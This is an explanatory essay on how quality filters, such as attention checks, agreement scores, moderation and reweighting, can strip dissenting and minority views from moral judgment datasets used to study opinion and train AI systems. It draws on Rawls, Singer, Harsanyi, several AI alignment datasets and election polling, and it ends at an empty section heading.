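# How quality filters on moral judgment data remove minority and dissenting views

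## Moral judgment datasets and why they are cleaned

A moral judgment dataset is a collection of people's answers to moral questions. Researchers gather the answers online, from volunteers or paid survey-takers, and use them to study moral opinion. AI developers use them to train and test systems that respond to moral questions. Most of them first delete or discount answers they think are unreliable, because some respondents click at random, misread the question or have the facts wrong. This step can also remove answers from people who read the question carefully and hold an unusual view. If it removes enough of them, the data come to resemble the opinions of the designers, who choose the questions, the tests and the cut-offs.

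### What the datasets contain and what they are for

In the simplest format, people give a verdict on an act. The Commonsense Norm Bank pairs short descriptions such as "stealing money if you are bored" with human judgments. Its makers used it to train Delphi, a language model that outputs a moral verdict on any situation a user types in. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) examines the dataset critically.

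Other datasets present dilemmas with two options. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested language models on three datasets, including MoralChoice, which has 1,367 such scenarios. In about half of these, both actions break some moral rule, for instance when a relative wants assisted suicide and the family must respect the wish or refuse it. Longer dilemmas often come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge whether the writer is at fault.

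In a newer format, people compare answers written by an AI system. For the Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked AI answers. Their instructions were to rely solely on their own opinions and values, so a ranking that nobody else gives can still be a good one.

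Delphi is an example of training on such data. To test a model, researchers put the same question to it and to people and see how far the two agree. Those people have often been through a filter already. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) took its human benchmark from two earlier samples, of 125 and 742 people, who had all passed attention and comprehension checks and a "use-me" item, which asks respondents whether the researchers should use their data. Developers also consult the public on policy. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked AI answers. The company compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages as a result. In *Descriptive AI Ethics*, Lima and Cha (2021) argue for consulting the public in general,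 because the people whom AI systems affect most should have a say in their design and corporations have incentives to ignore them.

A more theoretical use concerns moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) starts from the observation that nobody yet knows whether utilitarianism, deontology or some other theory is correct, and that a machine built on only one of them would probably go wrong. An alternative is to give each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses confidence in it, with all the credences adding up to 1. The system can then score an action by a weighted mean, one of the rules that *Accounting for Context* (2026) considers:

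score of action *a* = Σ (credence in theory *t*) × (rating of *a* by theory *t*)

The credences could come from public moral judgments, with a theory getting more weight if its verdicts match more of what people judge. Cleaning the judgments could then change what the system does. Suppose one theory rates an action +10 and has credence 0.6, while another rates it −20 and has credence 0.4. The action's weighted score is 6 − 8 = −2. If cleaning removes enough people who side with the second theory to move the credences to 0.7 and 0.3, the score becomes 7 − 6 = +1. Given an alternative that both theories rate at 0, the system now recommends the action it would have avoided before the cleaning.

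### Why researchers do not take answers as they come

Part of the problem is noise, meaning answers that do not express the respondent's view, such as random clicks and slips. Hardly anyone defends keeping noise that can be identified. Answers that reflect ignorance or partiality are harder to judge. A misinformed answer expresses what the respondent thinks at the time, though perhaps not what they would think if they knew more.

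In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue against relying on raw answers alone. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken by the hospital at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would receive a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. Survey respondents are under less pressure, but they too can be forgetful, confused, angry or prejudiced. Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice, held that Americans would reject the death penalty if they were better informed about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg similarly want to predict how people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial, a standard taken from a philosophical tradition about ideal observers.

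Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's main defence against the charge of paternalism is that people already accept the standard. Most of their respondents said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not influence who gets a kidney, so a judgment swayed by race is a mistake by the respondent's own standard. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) followed this reasoning and left race out of its patient descriptions. To test for ignorance, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their judgments change. To test for confusion, they would vary the number of facts about each patient, say three, six or nine, and look for facts that affect judgments only when participants see many of them. They admit that such a pattern might show sensitivity to context instead of confusion, and that they have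 not tested all of these ideas. They also observe that opponents in moral disputes routinely accuse each other of ignorance and bias, so a charge of error is often one side's argument in the dispute.

An answer that looks like a failure to engage can also be sincere. Some kidney allocation surveys let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) treats indecision as meaningful because it can signal an unresolved conflict between the respondent's values. A researcher in a hurry might discard the coin flips as lazy answers.

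An idealization filter drops, corrects or down-weights moral judgments to bring the data closer to what people would judge under better conditions. These conditions can be modest, such as having read the question, or demanding, such as being impartial. A good filter removes noise but keeps dissent, which here means a view that most of the sample rejects but that the respondent holds and would repeat with full understanding.

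### The kinds of filter

An attention check is a survey item that tests whether the respondent is reading. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* used a simple check that told participants to enter a certain digit. No moral opinion could lead an attentive person to enter a different one.

Other attention items can exclude people for sincere moral views. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a widely used survey of people's moral concerns, asks whether being good at math is relevant to right and wrong, and counts any positive answer as a failure. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, 159 people failed this item, and two of them objected. The researchers conceded that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, might sincerely think that skill at calculation has some bearing on ethics, and they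 removed only those who had also finished in under four minutes. The questionnaire has a second check, on whether it is better to do good than to do bad. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* excluded only the 11 people who failed both. Exclusions sometimes make little difference to the results. When *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* dropped 77 of its 2,212 participants over a catch item, no result changed significantly.

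A consistency test checks whether a respondent's answers contradict each other, or change when a question is repeated. Faunalytics, a research organisation that serves animal advocates, gives the example of asking "Do you usually make decisions quickly?" and later "Do you generally take a long time to make a decision?" The test flags anyone who strongly agrees with both.

A reflection test is meant to measure whether respondents think carefully or are open to changing their minds. In a typical item, respondents report how far they accept that their own beliefs might be wrong. Psychologists often collect these answers only to describe their participants, but the item becomes a filter when someone sets a minimum score and excludes people who fall below it.

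Designers can also rate the quality of respondents with an agreement score, based on how often a person's answers match those of other respondents or the designers. For example, *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), a study of computer-generated pictures of people in clothes, excluded annotators who disagreed with the majority in more than 60% of cases. This kind of score is the most obviously risky for moral questions, because dissent lowers it by definition. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and criticised the field's common habit of treating disagreement as noise.

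### Dropping a person, dropping an answer, lowering a weight

A respondent who fails a test may lose everything they contributed, or one answer, or only some influence. Recent datasets show all of these.

In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a set of 135 dilemmas from the Reddit forum and asked whether participants would revise their verdicts after seeing how other people had judged. Of the 2,171 people who completed the survey, they kept the 2,159 who passed at least two of three attention checks. Removing 12 people can shift a percentage for the whole sample by less than 0.6 of a point, whatever those 12 believed, so this filter can have distorted the overall results very little. Another 175 people had already left by withdrawing, declining consent or running out of time. The researchers separately removed 25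 poor-quality written explanations from 14 participants but kept those participants' verdicts.

OpenAI's CoVal dataset went much further in dropping answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1,000-person survey behind *Collective alignment*. Participants had also rated criteria for a good AI answer from −10 to 10, and could write their own. Language-model classifiers deleted criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". OpenAI released the remaining criteria, about 15,000 covering 986 prompts, as CoVal-full. It also released CoVal-core, a shorter version with at most four criteria per prompt, all highly rated and compatible with one another.

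The classifiers were mostly meant to remove noise. The core version also loses criteria that somebody stated clearly and meant, if they conflict with more popular ones or rank too low. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria includes a request for Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice, and an opposing request to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Neither is in the core list, which calls for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

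The CoVal validation study could not have detected the loss of minority criteria. When 982 people ranked new AI answers, scores from CoVal-full put 75% of the pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking, and scores from CoVal-core put 76% in the same order. A criterion that matters only to a small minority barely changes the average ranking, so deleting it does not noticeably reduce agreement with that ranking.

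Lowering a weight keeps everyone in the data but makes some count for less. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, did this with comments on 600 highly controversial posts from the Reddit forum. A language model rated each comment from 1 to 5 on qualities that included justification, deliberation, fairness and lack of bias. For claims about harm and intent, the weight of a comment was

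weight = (justification + deliberation) × lack of bias

which runs from 2 to 50, so that one comment with top marks outweighs 24 with bottom marks. A program then looked for the account of each conflict that contradicted the least total weight, and fixed rules turned that account into a verdict. The verdict differed from Reddit's own in 372 of the 600 cases, most often by finding fault where Reddit had found none.

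The weights only partly explain that 62%. Reddit's official verdict is the label on the most upvoted comment, and the fixed rules, under which intentional harm always means fault, could have overturned some verdicts even with equal weights. Human reviewers agreed with the new verdicts 86% of the time on a subset of 50 posts, but the paper acknowledges that reviewers bring their own moral sensibilities and that the language model's cultural biases may affect the result. A commenter who argues from scripture or family duty, in a style the model rates poorly, would still be in the dataset but would have almost no influence on the verdict.

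### Two senses of "representative"

Surveys of moral opinion often aim for a representative sample, which can mean one that matches the population's mix of groups, such as sex, religion and education level, or one that matches its mix of views. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Talat and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they asked what Delphi's makers meant by calling their data diverse. They argued that diversity of background and diversity of moral opinion are separate claims, and that demographic traits are at best an imperfect proxy for what people believe.

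A sample can fail in either sense before any filter runs. OpenAI required its participants to read English and acknowledged that this biased the selection. Cleaning adds another problem, because designers can restore the mix of groups without restoring the mix of views. For example, a sample of 1,000 people might include 200 members of a religious minority, of whom 120 call some act wrong and 80 call it acceptable. If a test removes 60 of the 120 and nobody else, the minority shrinks to 140. The designers can then reweight the sample, counting each remaining member about 1.43 times so that the group again makes up a fifth of the total. But the share of its members who call the act wrong has still fallen from 60% to 43%, so the group's majority view has become its minority view.

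Whether this damages the data depends on how the 60 people who were removed chose their answers. If they were clicking at random, 43% is the better estimate of what the group thinks. If they meant what they said, the sample still has the right number of religious respondents but misrepresents what religious people believe. The question is when cleaning keeps the population's mix of groups but loses its mix of views.

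## Deciding what counts as an error in a moral judgment

To find out whether those 60 people clicked at random or meant what they said, a designer has to define a mistaken answer before setting any cut-offs. A rule such as "exclude anyone who fails two checks out of three" sets how many failures to tolerate, but it doesn't help if the designer is counting the wrong things as failures. Moral surveys, unlike arithmetic tests, have no answer key that all sides accept, so the designer has to look at how respondents answer when someone asks them again or explains the question.

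### Four things behind an unusual answer

Suppose a survey asks whether it is wrong to keep a wallet found in the street if its owner is rich. Nearly everyone says yes, but one respondent says it is fine. That answer could be a slip, if the respondent pressed the wrong button, or a misunderstanding, if they took "keep" to mean "keep safe until the owner turns up". The respondent could also have an unsettled opinion and might answer differently tomorrow. The remaining possibility is dissent, where the respondent thinks that rich people have no strong claim to small sums they have lost and would say so if asked.

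| What lies behind the answer | When someone asks again | When someone explains the question |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The answer does not come back | The respondent disowns it |
| Misunderstanding | The answer usually comes back | The respondent changes it and keeps to the new one |
| Unsettled opinion | The answer varies | The answer still varies |
| Dissent | The answer comes back | The respondent stands by it |

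People may change their answer when asked a second time because they slipped or because they are undecided. It can take a third or fourth asking to tell which, since someone who slipped returns to a consistent verdict and someone who is undecided keeps changing their answer.

Asking the question again is a good way to tell slips from sincere answers. Suppose 5% of people sincerely think keeping the wallet is fine, and everyone presses the wrong button 5% of the time. The first time they are asked, 4.75% of people sincerely answer "fine" (0.05 × 0.95), and another 4.75% think it is wrong but press "fine" by mistake (0.95 × 0.05). A single "fine" answer is therefore as likely to be a slip as a sincere view. If everyone is asked twice, about 4.5% sincerely answer "fine" both times, while only 0.24% think it is wrong but press "fine" both times, so 95% of the repeated "fine" answers are sincere.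 This calculation assumes that one slip does not make another more likely, which is not true of a respondent who always presses the left-hand button. To detect that, the designer would have to swap the buttons between askings.

Repeating a question does little to expose a misunderstanding, because people tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. Explaining the question can expose one, but it can also turn into persuasion. An interviewer who says that "keep" means "keep for good" is clarifying the question, but one who adds "and think how the owner would feel" has started to argue. A dissenter who then gives way out of politeness will look like someone who had misunderstood. Asking respondents to restate the question in their own words before they answer is safer. If the restatement is correct and the answer stays the same, the designer has good evidence of dissent.

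These signs show only whether an answer expresses a view the respondent holds, not whether a dissenting view is right. An unsettled opinion is also a fact about the respondent, and the designer can record it as unsettled instead of dropping it.

### Scripture, refusals and harmless wrongs

Suppose a respondent says that lending money at interest is wrong because scripture forbids it. The answer survives repetition and explanation, so it is dissent, but a designer might still want to drop it as religious and not moral. Talat and colleagues come close to giving a reason. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon", and they object that counting religious rules and medical advice as morality mixes several kinds of judgment. They also note that "should" can refer to a person's desires, goals or obligations. The objection is fair if the respondent is only reporting what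 a church forbids. But it doesn't apply to someone who believes the act is wrong because God forbids it, since that person is making a moral judgment and giving the reason for it. A follow-up question would show which of these the respondent means.

Other respondents reject the terms of a dilemma. In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone throws a switch and diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A respondent who proposes shouting a warning has probably misunderstood the set-up, and may choose an option after hearing that nobody would hear the shout. Another respondent says that no one has the right to decide who dies, and still says so after hearing the set-up explained. This is a moral position, but a form with two buttons cannot record it. The respondent has to skip the question or press one of the buttons anyway, and either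 will look like carelessness in the data.

A third sort of respondent calls a harmless act wrong. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, retells a story that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt used in his research. A brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said it was wrong. They gave inbreeding as a reason, then remembered the contraception. They also suggested that the siblings might be hurt, though the story made clear that they were not. Many ended by saying that they could not explain why it was wrong but knew that it was.

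The respondents' reasons for condemning the siblings failed once they recalled the facts, but they kept their verdict. A filter that required a sound reason for each verdict would remove many of these respondents, who are in the majority here. A designer could reasonably suspect that some of them still misunderstood the case, because they may never have believed that the siblings would be unharmed and may have been judging incest as it usually happens. Asking respondents what they expect to happen to the brother and sister would test this. If they accept that no harm will follow and still call the act wrong, their moral view does not depend on harm.

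### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) tried to say whose moral judgments deserve attention without first saying which judgments are correct. He wanted principles that could settle conflicts of interest, and he modeled his search on inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports conclusions. Logicians study how competent investigators weigh evidence and try to state the rules those investigators follow. Rawls proposed to do the same with people who are good at judging moral questions.

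Rawls's competent judge has at least normal intelligence, which he described as what intelligence tests are meant to measure. The judge knows the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person knows about the world. The judge is also reasonable, which to Rawls meant using inductive logic to decide what to believe, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and trying to know and allow for one's own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings. The judge also has sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, gained by experiencing those interests or by imagining what they mean to others.

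Even a competent judge sometimes judges badly, so Rawls added conditions for what he called considered judgments. The judge must not face punishment for the verdict or gain from it, must have looked carefully into the facts, and must have given everyone concerned a fair chance to state their side. The case must be a real conflict, preferably of an ordinary kind. The judge must feel certain of the verdict and reach it without consciously applying an ethical theory. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.

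Rawls then looked for a set of principles that would yield the same verdicts, case by case, if someone applied them deliberately. He thought a principle gained support if competent judges already seemed to follow it by intuition. That argument would be circular if judges had to accept the principle to count as competent, so he insisted that "a competent moral judge must not be defined in terms of what he says". He added that ideologies break this rule by claiming a monopoly on truth and justice for one race, class or institution.

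A designer who calls respondents careless because they approve of something shocking fails Rawls's test, because the designer has defined competence by the verdict. Delphi's makers did something similar when they assessed the model. Three of them marked the outputs that they deemed "approximately correct", as Talat and colleagues point out.

Rawls did, however, let verdicts affect which judgments count. Under the stability condition, if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the other way and the rest cannot say, none of their judgments counts. A competent person who disagrees with nearly all the others presumably has no stable judgment either. Rawls thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment that competent people dispute. The condition makes sense for someone looking for secure starting points for a theory, but in a survey of what the public thinks, it would remove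 the disagreement the survey is meant to measure.

Several of his other conditions would also be harmful as survey filters. He excluded hypothetical cases, which make up most of the dilemmas in moral judgment datasets. He also excluded judgments made by consciously applying a principle, to keep his test of principles fair and not because he thought such judgments were poor. A survey that copied this rule would lose the judgments of strict utilitarians and of believers who reason systematically from religious principles.

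### How neutral the traits are

Rawls defined his traits without reference to any moral view, and he thought that people everywhere could have them to some degree. But a trait defined this way can still be more common among people on one side of a moral question. For example, schooling raises scores on intelligence tests, so a minimum score removes more people with little schooling, whatever their moral views. Rawls limited this problem by requiring only normal intelligence. He argued that ordinary people have moral insight as well as brilliant people.

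Selecting participants for their knowledge is harder to defend once someone has to measure that knowledge. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, participants had submitted confused or spam-like statements.

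Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But the screen required people to have both read about AI and talked about it recently, which fewer people will have done than have heard of ChatGPT. Even a 58% pass rate would exclude 42% of adults. Although the sample matched the country on age, gender, income and region, it could still have missed the views of people who have no interest in AI or prefer to avoid it, and who may well want different rules for it.

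The most contentious trait is the willingness to question one's own beliefs. Rawls wanted judges to use inductive logic to decide what to believe. In the same article, he observed that religious beliefs held on faith do not usually meet that standard, and that believers often say so. A devout respondent who answers from faith therefore seems to fall short of his definition of a reasonable person, while a secular respondent who is just as sure that suffering is bad may never have to produce evidence for it. But Rawls also thought it unjust to repress people for holding beliefs without evidence, and required evidence only when they acted on a belief in a way that substantially interfered with others. It is hard to say whether a survey answer meets that condition, because giving one interferes with nobody, but a developer may use it to train a system that advises millions.

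Rawls could reply that he asked for an open mind, not doubt, and that many believers weigh reasons carefully. He chose the traits he required because he thought people need them to learn anything. One of them, sympathetic knowledge, favours groups that other filters deplete, but none of the filters described so far tests for it. On a question about debt or welfare, a poor respondent may have more of it than a graduate with a perfect attention score.

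A filter that selects for competence could favor some moral views over others even if competent people's judgments are better evidence about morality.

### Removing judgments for what they say or where they come from

Some philosophers would exclude certain judgments rather than the people who make them. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), defended a version of utilitarianism that adds up people's preferences. He first corrected the preferences for factual error and careless reasoning, then excluded those he considered antisocial, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Without this exclusion, a large enough crowd that enjoyed seeing one person humiliated could make the humiliation right. Harsanyi argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so people's hostile preferences have no claim to be counted, although the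 people who hold them remain members of the moral community.

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), defended this kind of exclusion in general. He distinguished input filters, which remove preferences before anyone adds them up, from output filters, such as rights that rule out certain results whatever people prefer. One of his arguments for input filters was that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone ashamed of their envy might be glad to have it left out.

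A judgment might also be removed because of where it came from. Peter Singer, in *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), attacked Rawls's method, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until the two agree. Singer suggested that the particular judgments probably derive from discarded religious systems, warped attitudes to sex, and customs that once helped groups survive. If so, it would be better to set them aside and start from self-evident axioms. Schmidt, in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, reconstructs the alternative that Singer found in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, which starts from principles of justice, prudence and benevolence and works out what follows. On this view, agreement with common-sense morality may help persuade people of the result but does nothing to justify it.

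In 2005 Singer added evolution to the list of suspect origins. People love their children more than their cousins and their cousins more than strangers, as natural selection would produce, and he doubted that intuitions with such a history have any authority. *Fresh Air?* identifies his target as the use of intuitions as data for testing moral principles, for instance when people reject utilitarianism because it could permit killing one person to give many others a small benefit. Singer was writing about philosophical method, not surveys, but a survey designer who shared his suspicion would have a reason to discount any answer that seemed to come from a religious upbringing.

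Secular judgments have causes too. The idea that everyone's good matters equally is prominent in Christian ethics, and a historian could explain it by the social function of the religion. Evolution could also explain it, since moral thinking may have spread because it helped people cooperate. If a suspect history disqualifies a belief, Singer's own axioms may fail too. He could answer that they still look self-evident after reflection, whatever their history, but many believers would say the same about God's commands. A designer who applied this test of a belief's history evenly would have almost no judgments left, and applying it only to religious answers would be taking sides. Singer later softened his position on method. Schmidt quotes him as saying that he does not object to reflective equilibrium if it is wide enough to let people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs.

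A judgment may still be excluded for its content, even if it should not be excluded for its origin. A respondent might say that Black patients should wait longer for kidneys because they are Black, and repeat this after a full explanation. By the two signs this is dissent, but there is a good case for keeping it from influencing an allocation system. The public is consulted because each person counts equally, and this respondent wants some people to count for less. This argument applies only to a narrow range of views, unlike the argument from origins.

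The designer still has to decide at what stage to filter out the answer. Deleting it from a study of public opinion would make racism look rarer than it is. If the answer stays in the record but a rule prevents the allocation system from acting on it, the study remains accurate and the patients are protected. Such a rule is an output filter in Goodin's sense. It needs to be narrow, because under a loose definition of "hateful" a moderator could remove a traditional religious view of marriage as easily as a racial insult.

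Filters based only on wording can also misclassify criteria. One prompt in OpenAI's CoVal dataset came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women. A participant wrote the criterion "Encourage advertising job roles for men only or suggesting it through other means". Participants also rated their own criteria, and the negative rating on this one means the writer wanted the AI to avoid doing it. A filter that used only the text could have treated the criterion as a sexist demand and deleted an objection to discrimination. Hitzig and colleagues kept it, but their classifiers removed other criteria for being "excessively subjective", a standard that could easily exclude sincere moral opinions. They do not report the number removed.

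### What one public exercise removed

In the chatbot exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, poorly phrased or technically infeasible, according to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*. They also removed statements about what the product could do rather than what values it should have. The organisers wrote these criteria in advance. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

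Moderators removed 852 of the 1,127 statements that participants submitted, or about three quarters, leaving 275. Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason, so it is unclear how many statements the moderators removed as hateful, or how many sincere views they ruled irrelevant. Most of the 852 may have been duplicates and nonsense, in which case the public lost little.

Some of the published examples are debatable. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. They also removed a statement that people with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI. Both statements are clear and express views about crime that many people would defend. They do not fit the exercise, which could only use instructions about how a chatbot should reply, but that is a limit of the format, not a mistake by the participants. Anthropic acknowledges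 that "Reasonable people can disagree with our decisions".

After moderation the organisers selected statements by agreement. Software had sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and each statement received a score:

score of statement *s* = (probability that a member of group A agrees with *s*) × (probability that a member of group B agrees with *s*)

Huang and colleagues explain that multiplying the probabilities protects each group from being outvoted by the other, because a statement that one group rejects gets a low score however popular it is with the other. The organisers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. A statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees with it.

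This step removed a call for AI to put the common good before individual rights, and another for it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Nobody had to judge either to be an error, and choosing rules that both groups can accept is a reasonable way to write one constitution for everybody. But the finished document leaves out one of the main moral disagreements among the participants.

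### No neutral way to idealize

Moderating a statement, screening for knowledge and asking for an open mind all depend on a view about which conditions improve a judgment. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what could justify preferring the judgments people would make under improved conditions to the ones they actually make. The answer is easy if the judgments are meant to track something independent of them. People trust a working thermometer over a broken one because the temperature is there whether or not anyone reads it. But on some theories, value, moral or otherwise, is just what people would favour under ideal conditions. Enoch argued that defenders of these theories cannot give the easy answer, because their theories leave nothing independent to track.

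Designers face a similar choice. If they only want to report public opinion, it is unclear why they should replace people's actual opinions with better-informed ones. They can say the better-informed opinions are closer to the moral truth, but then they have taken a position on what helps people find that truth, and some respondents will disagree with that position.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith pointed out that the same person can be idealized in many ways, which may lead to different conclusions. A woman torn about assisted suicide might change her mind in one direction after a month of reading medical statistics, and in the other after a month of visiting dying patients with her priest. Both would leave her better informed, and she might be certain after either. Carlsmith doubted that there is always a fact about a person that settles which idealized version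 has the authority. People ultimately have to use their own values to decide which of their possible selves to trust, but when a designer chooses the procedure, the decision depends on the designer's values instead.

The best defence of correcting moral judgments by a standard is that respondents already accept it, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argued for their kidney surveys. This works well when respondents do accept the standard, as most did about race. It is weaker when people disagree about the right conditions for making a judgment. Some respondents would want time alone to think, and others would want to pray or ask their elders, so a filter built around any one of these would correct the other respondents by a standard they had not accepted.

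Some forms of idealization are still less arbitrary than others. Almost anyone who pressed the wrong button would want the answer corrected, and most people who misread a question would want to answer it again. Far fewer would agree that their answer should count for less because they learned it in church.

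## What removal does to the numbers

Once designers have decided what counts as an error, the effect of removing people can mostly be calculated. In an invented survey, 1,000 people say whether some act is wrong. Of these, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B, which could be a religious minority. In group A, 160 people (20%) call the act wrong, and in group B 140 (70%) do, so 30% of the whole sample does. Everyone understands the question and answers sincerely, so a perfect filter would remove nobody.

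### A filter that removes both views equally

Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B fail an attention check, and that within each group failing is unrelated to what people think of the act. Members of B might fail more often because more of them are reading in a second language, for example. The filter leaves 720 members of A, of whom 144 call the act wrong, and 140 members of B, of whom 98 do. Group B shrinks from 20% of the sample to 16.3%. Because its members condemn the act more often, the overall share who call it wrong falls from 30% to 28.1% (242 of 860).

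Reweighting repairs this completely. The designers count each remaining member of A 1.11 times (800/720) and each remaining member of B 1.43 times (200/140). Since 20% of A and 70% of B still call the act wrong, the total returns to 30%. In general:

estimate = Σ (group's share of the population) × (share of its remaining members who hold the view)

*Kpop* (2021), a paper on survey weighting, states the assumption behind this formula, which is that within each group, the people in the data and the people missing from it have the same distribution of views. Statisticians usually make this assumption about people who never answered the survey, but the arithmetic is the same for people whose answers the designers deleted.

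### A filter that removes more of one view

Now suppose the check again removes 60 members of B, but 56 come from the 140 who call the act wrong and only 4 from the 60 who do not. This could happen if the wording of the check confuses the group's most devout members. Of the 140 people left in B, 84 call the act wrong, which lowers the share from 70% to 60%. Group A loses 10% of each side, as before.

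Reweighting now gives 28% instead of 30%, because it scales up B's split of 84 people to 56 to 120 to 80. As in the earlier example of a religious minority, this restores the group's size but not its mix of views, and a table of the sample's demographics would look correct.

The cause is within-group selection, meaning removal that falls more heavily on one view than on another among members of the same group. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, describes two ways it can arise. Some unmeasured trait may affect both a person's answer and their chance of staying in the data, or the answer itself may affect that chance. He writes the chance as

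probability of staying = g(γ₀ + γ_X × X + γ_Y × Y)

where X stands for measured traits such as age, Y for the person's answer, and g converts the sum into a probability. Ordinary weighting assumes that γ_Y is zero.

If an unmeasured trait is responsible, designers can sometimes fix the problem by measuring that trait. Suppose 75 members of B worship every week, and 70 of them call the act wrong. Of the other 125, 70 call it wrong and 55 don't. If the check removes 80% of the weekly worshippers, whatever their views, and none of the others, it removes 56 people who call the act wrong and 4 who don't, as in the example. Designers who know who worships weekly can count each of the 15 remaining worshippers five times and recover the true 70%. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) recommends including every variable that has an important effect on who is in the sample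 and might predict the answer.

Measuring more traits doesn't help correct for removal if the filter depends on the answer itself, as an agreement score does. Two weekly worshippers of the same age and schooling then have different chances of having their answers kept because they disagree about the act being judged.

Collecting more data doesn't help either. Bailey uses an equation by the statistician Meng, which divides the error into three factors:

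error = (correlation between staying in the data and holding the view) × √(number removed / number kept) × (standard deviation of the view)

For group B, the three factors are −0.33, √(60/140) = 0.65 and 0.46. Their product is −0.10, which is the 10-point drop in the group's figure. In a survey ten times as large, the filter would remove 600 members of B and keep 1,400, and all three factors would stay the same. The larger survey would have less random error, so the wrong figure would look more precise.

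### Evidence from election polls

Elections are useful for studying this problem because the true result eventually becomes known. In the last two weeks of the 2020 US presidential campaign, national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by 3.9 points on average. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, adjusted poll data to match the actual result and found that the mix of ages, races and education levels hardly had to change. One explanation they consider is that the Republicans who answered polls were less likely to support Donald Trump than those who refused. They could not confirm it because the votes of the people who refused are unknown.

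*Reluctant Republicans?* (2022) had data on people who refused as well as people who answered. Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely than Republicans to cooperate with telephone interviewers, and 6 points more likely than independents, even after adjustment for traits such as age and for where people lived. Bailey estimated how such differences could affect the results of a 2019 survey. With a model that allowed people's views to affect whether they responded, Trump's estimated support in the Midwest was 10 points higher than with ordinary weighting. The size of that gap is uncertain because the model relies on the assumption that the survey's methods of encouraging responses work equally well on people with different views.

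In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026), of the polling organisation Pew, tested three filters on 11,114 Americans who took an online survey just after the 2024 presidential election. Trap questions, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station, removed 18% of them. A commercial screening system would have removed 48%, and requiring a match in a national voter file would have removed 64%. Mercer weighted the full sample and each filtered one to the same figures for age, sex, education, race and region. Trump, who had won the election, was tied with Kamala Harris in the full sample, but Harris led by 3 points after the trap questions, 6 after the commercial screening and 7 after the voter-file match.

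Some of this shift came from removing real noise. According to Mercer, many insincere respondents said they had voted for the winner, while the sincere respondents included too many Harris voters. The two errors had cancelled each other out in the full sample. But the voter-file filter removed mostly sincere people, many of whom didn't want to give their name and address.

An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a filter has done no damage. In the invented survey, if the share calling the act wrong fell to 60% in group B and rose to 22.5% in group A, the reweighted total would still be exactly 30%.

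### The odds rule

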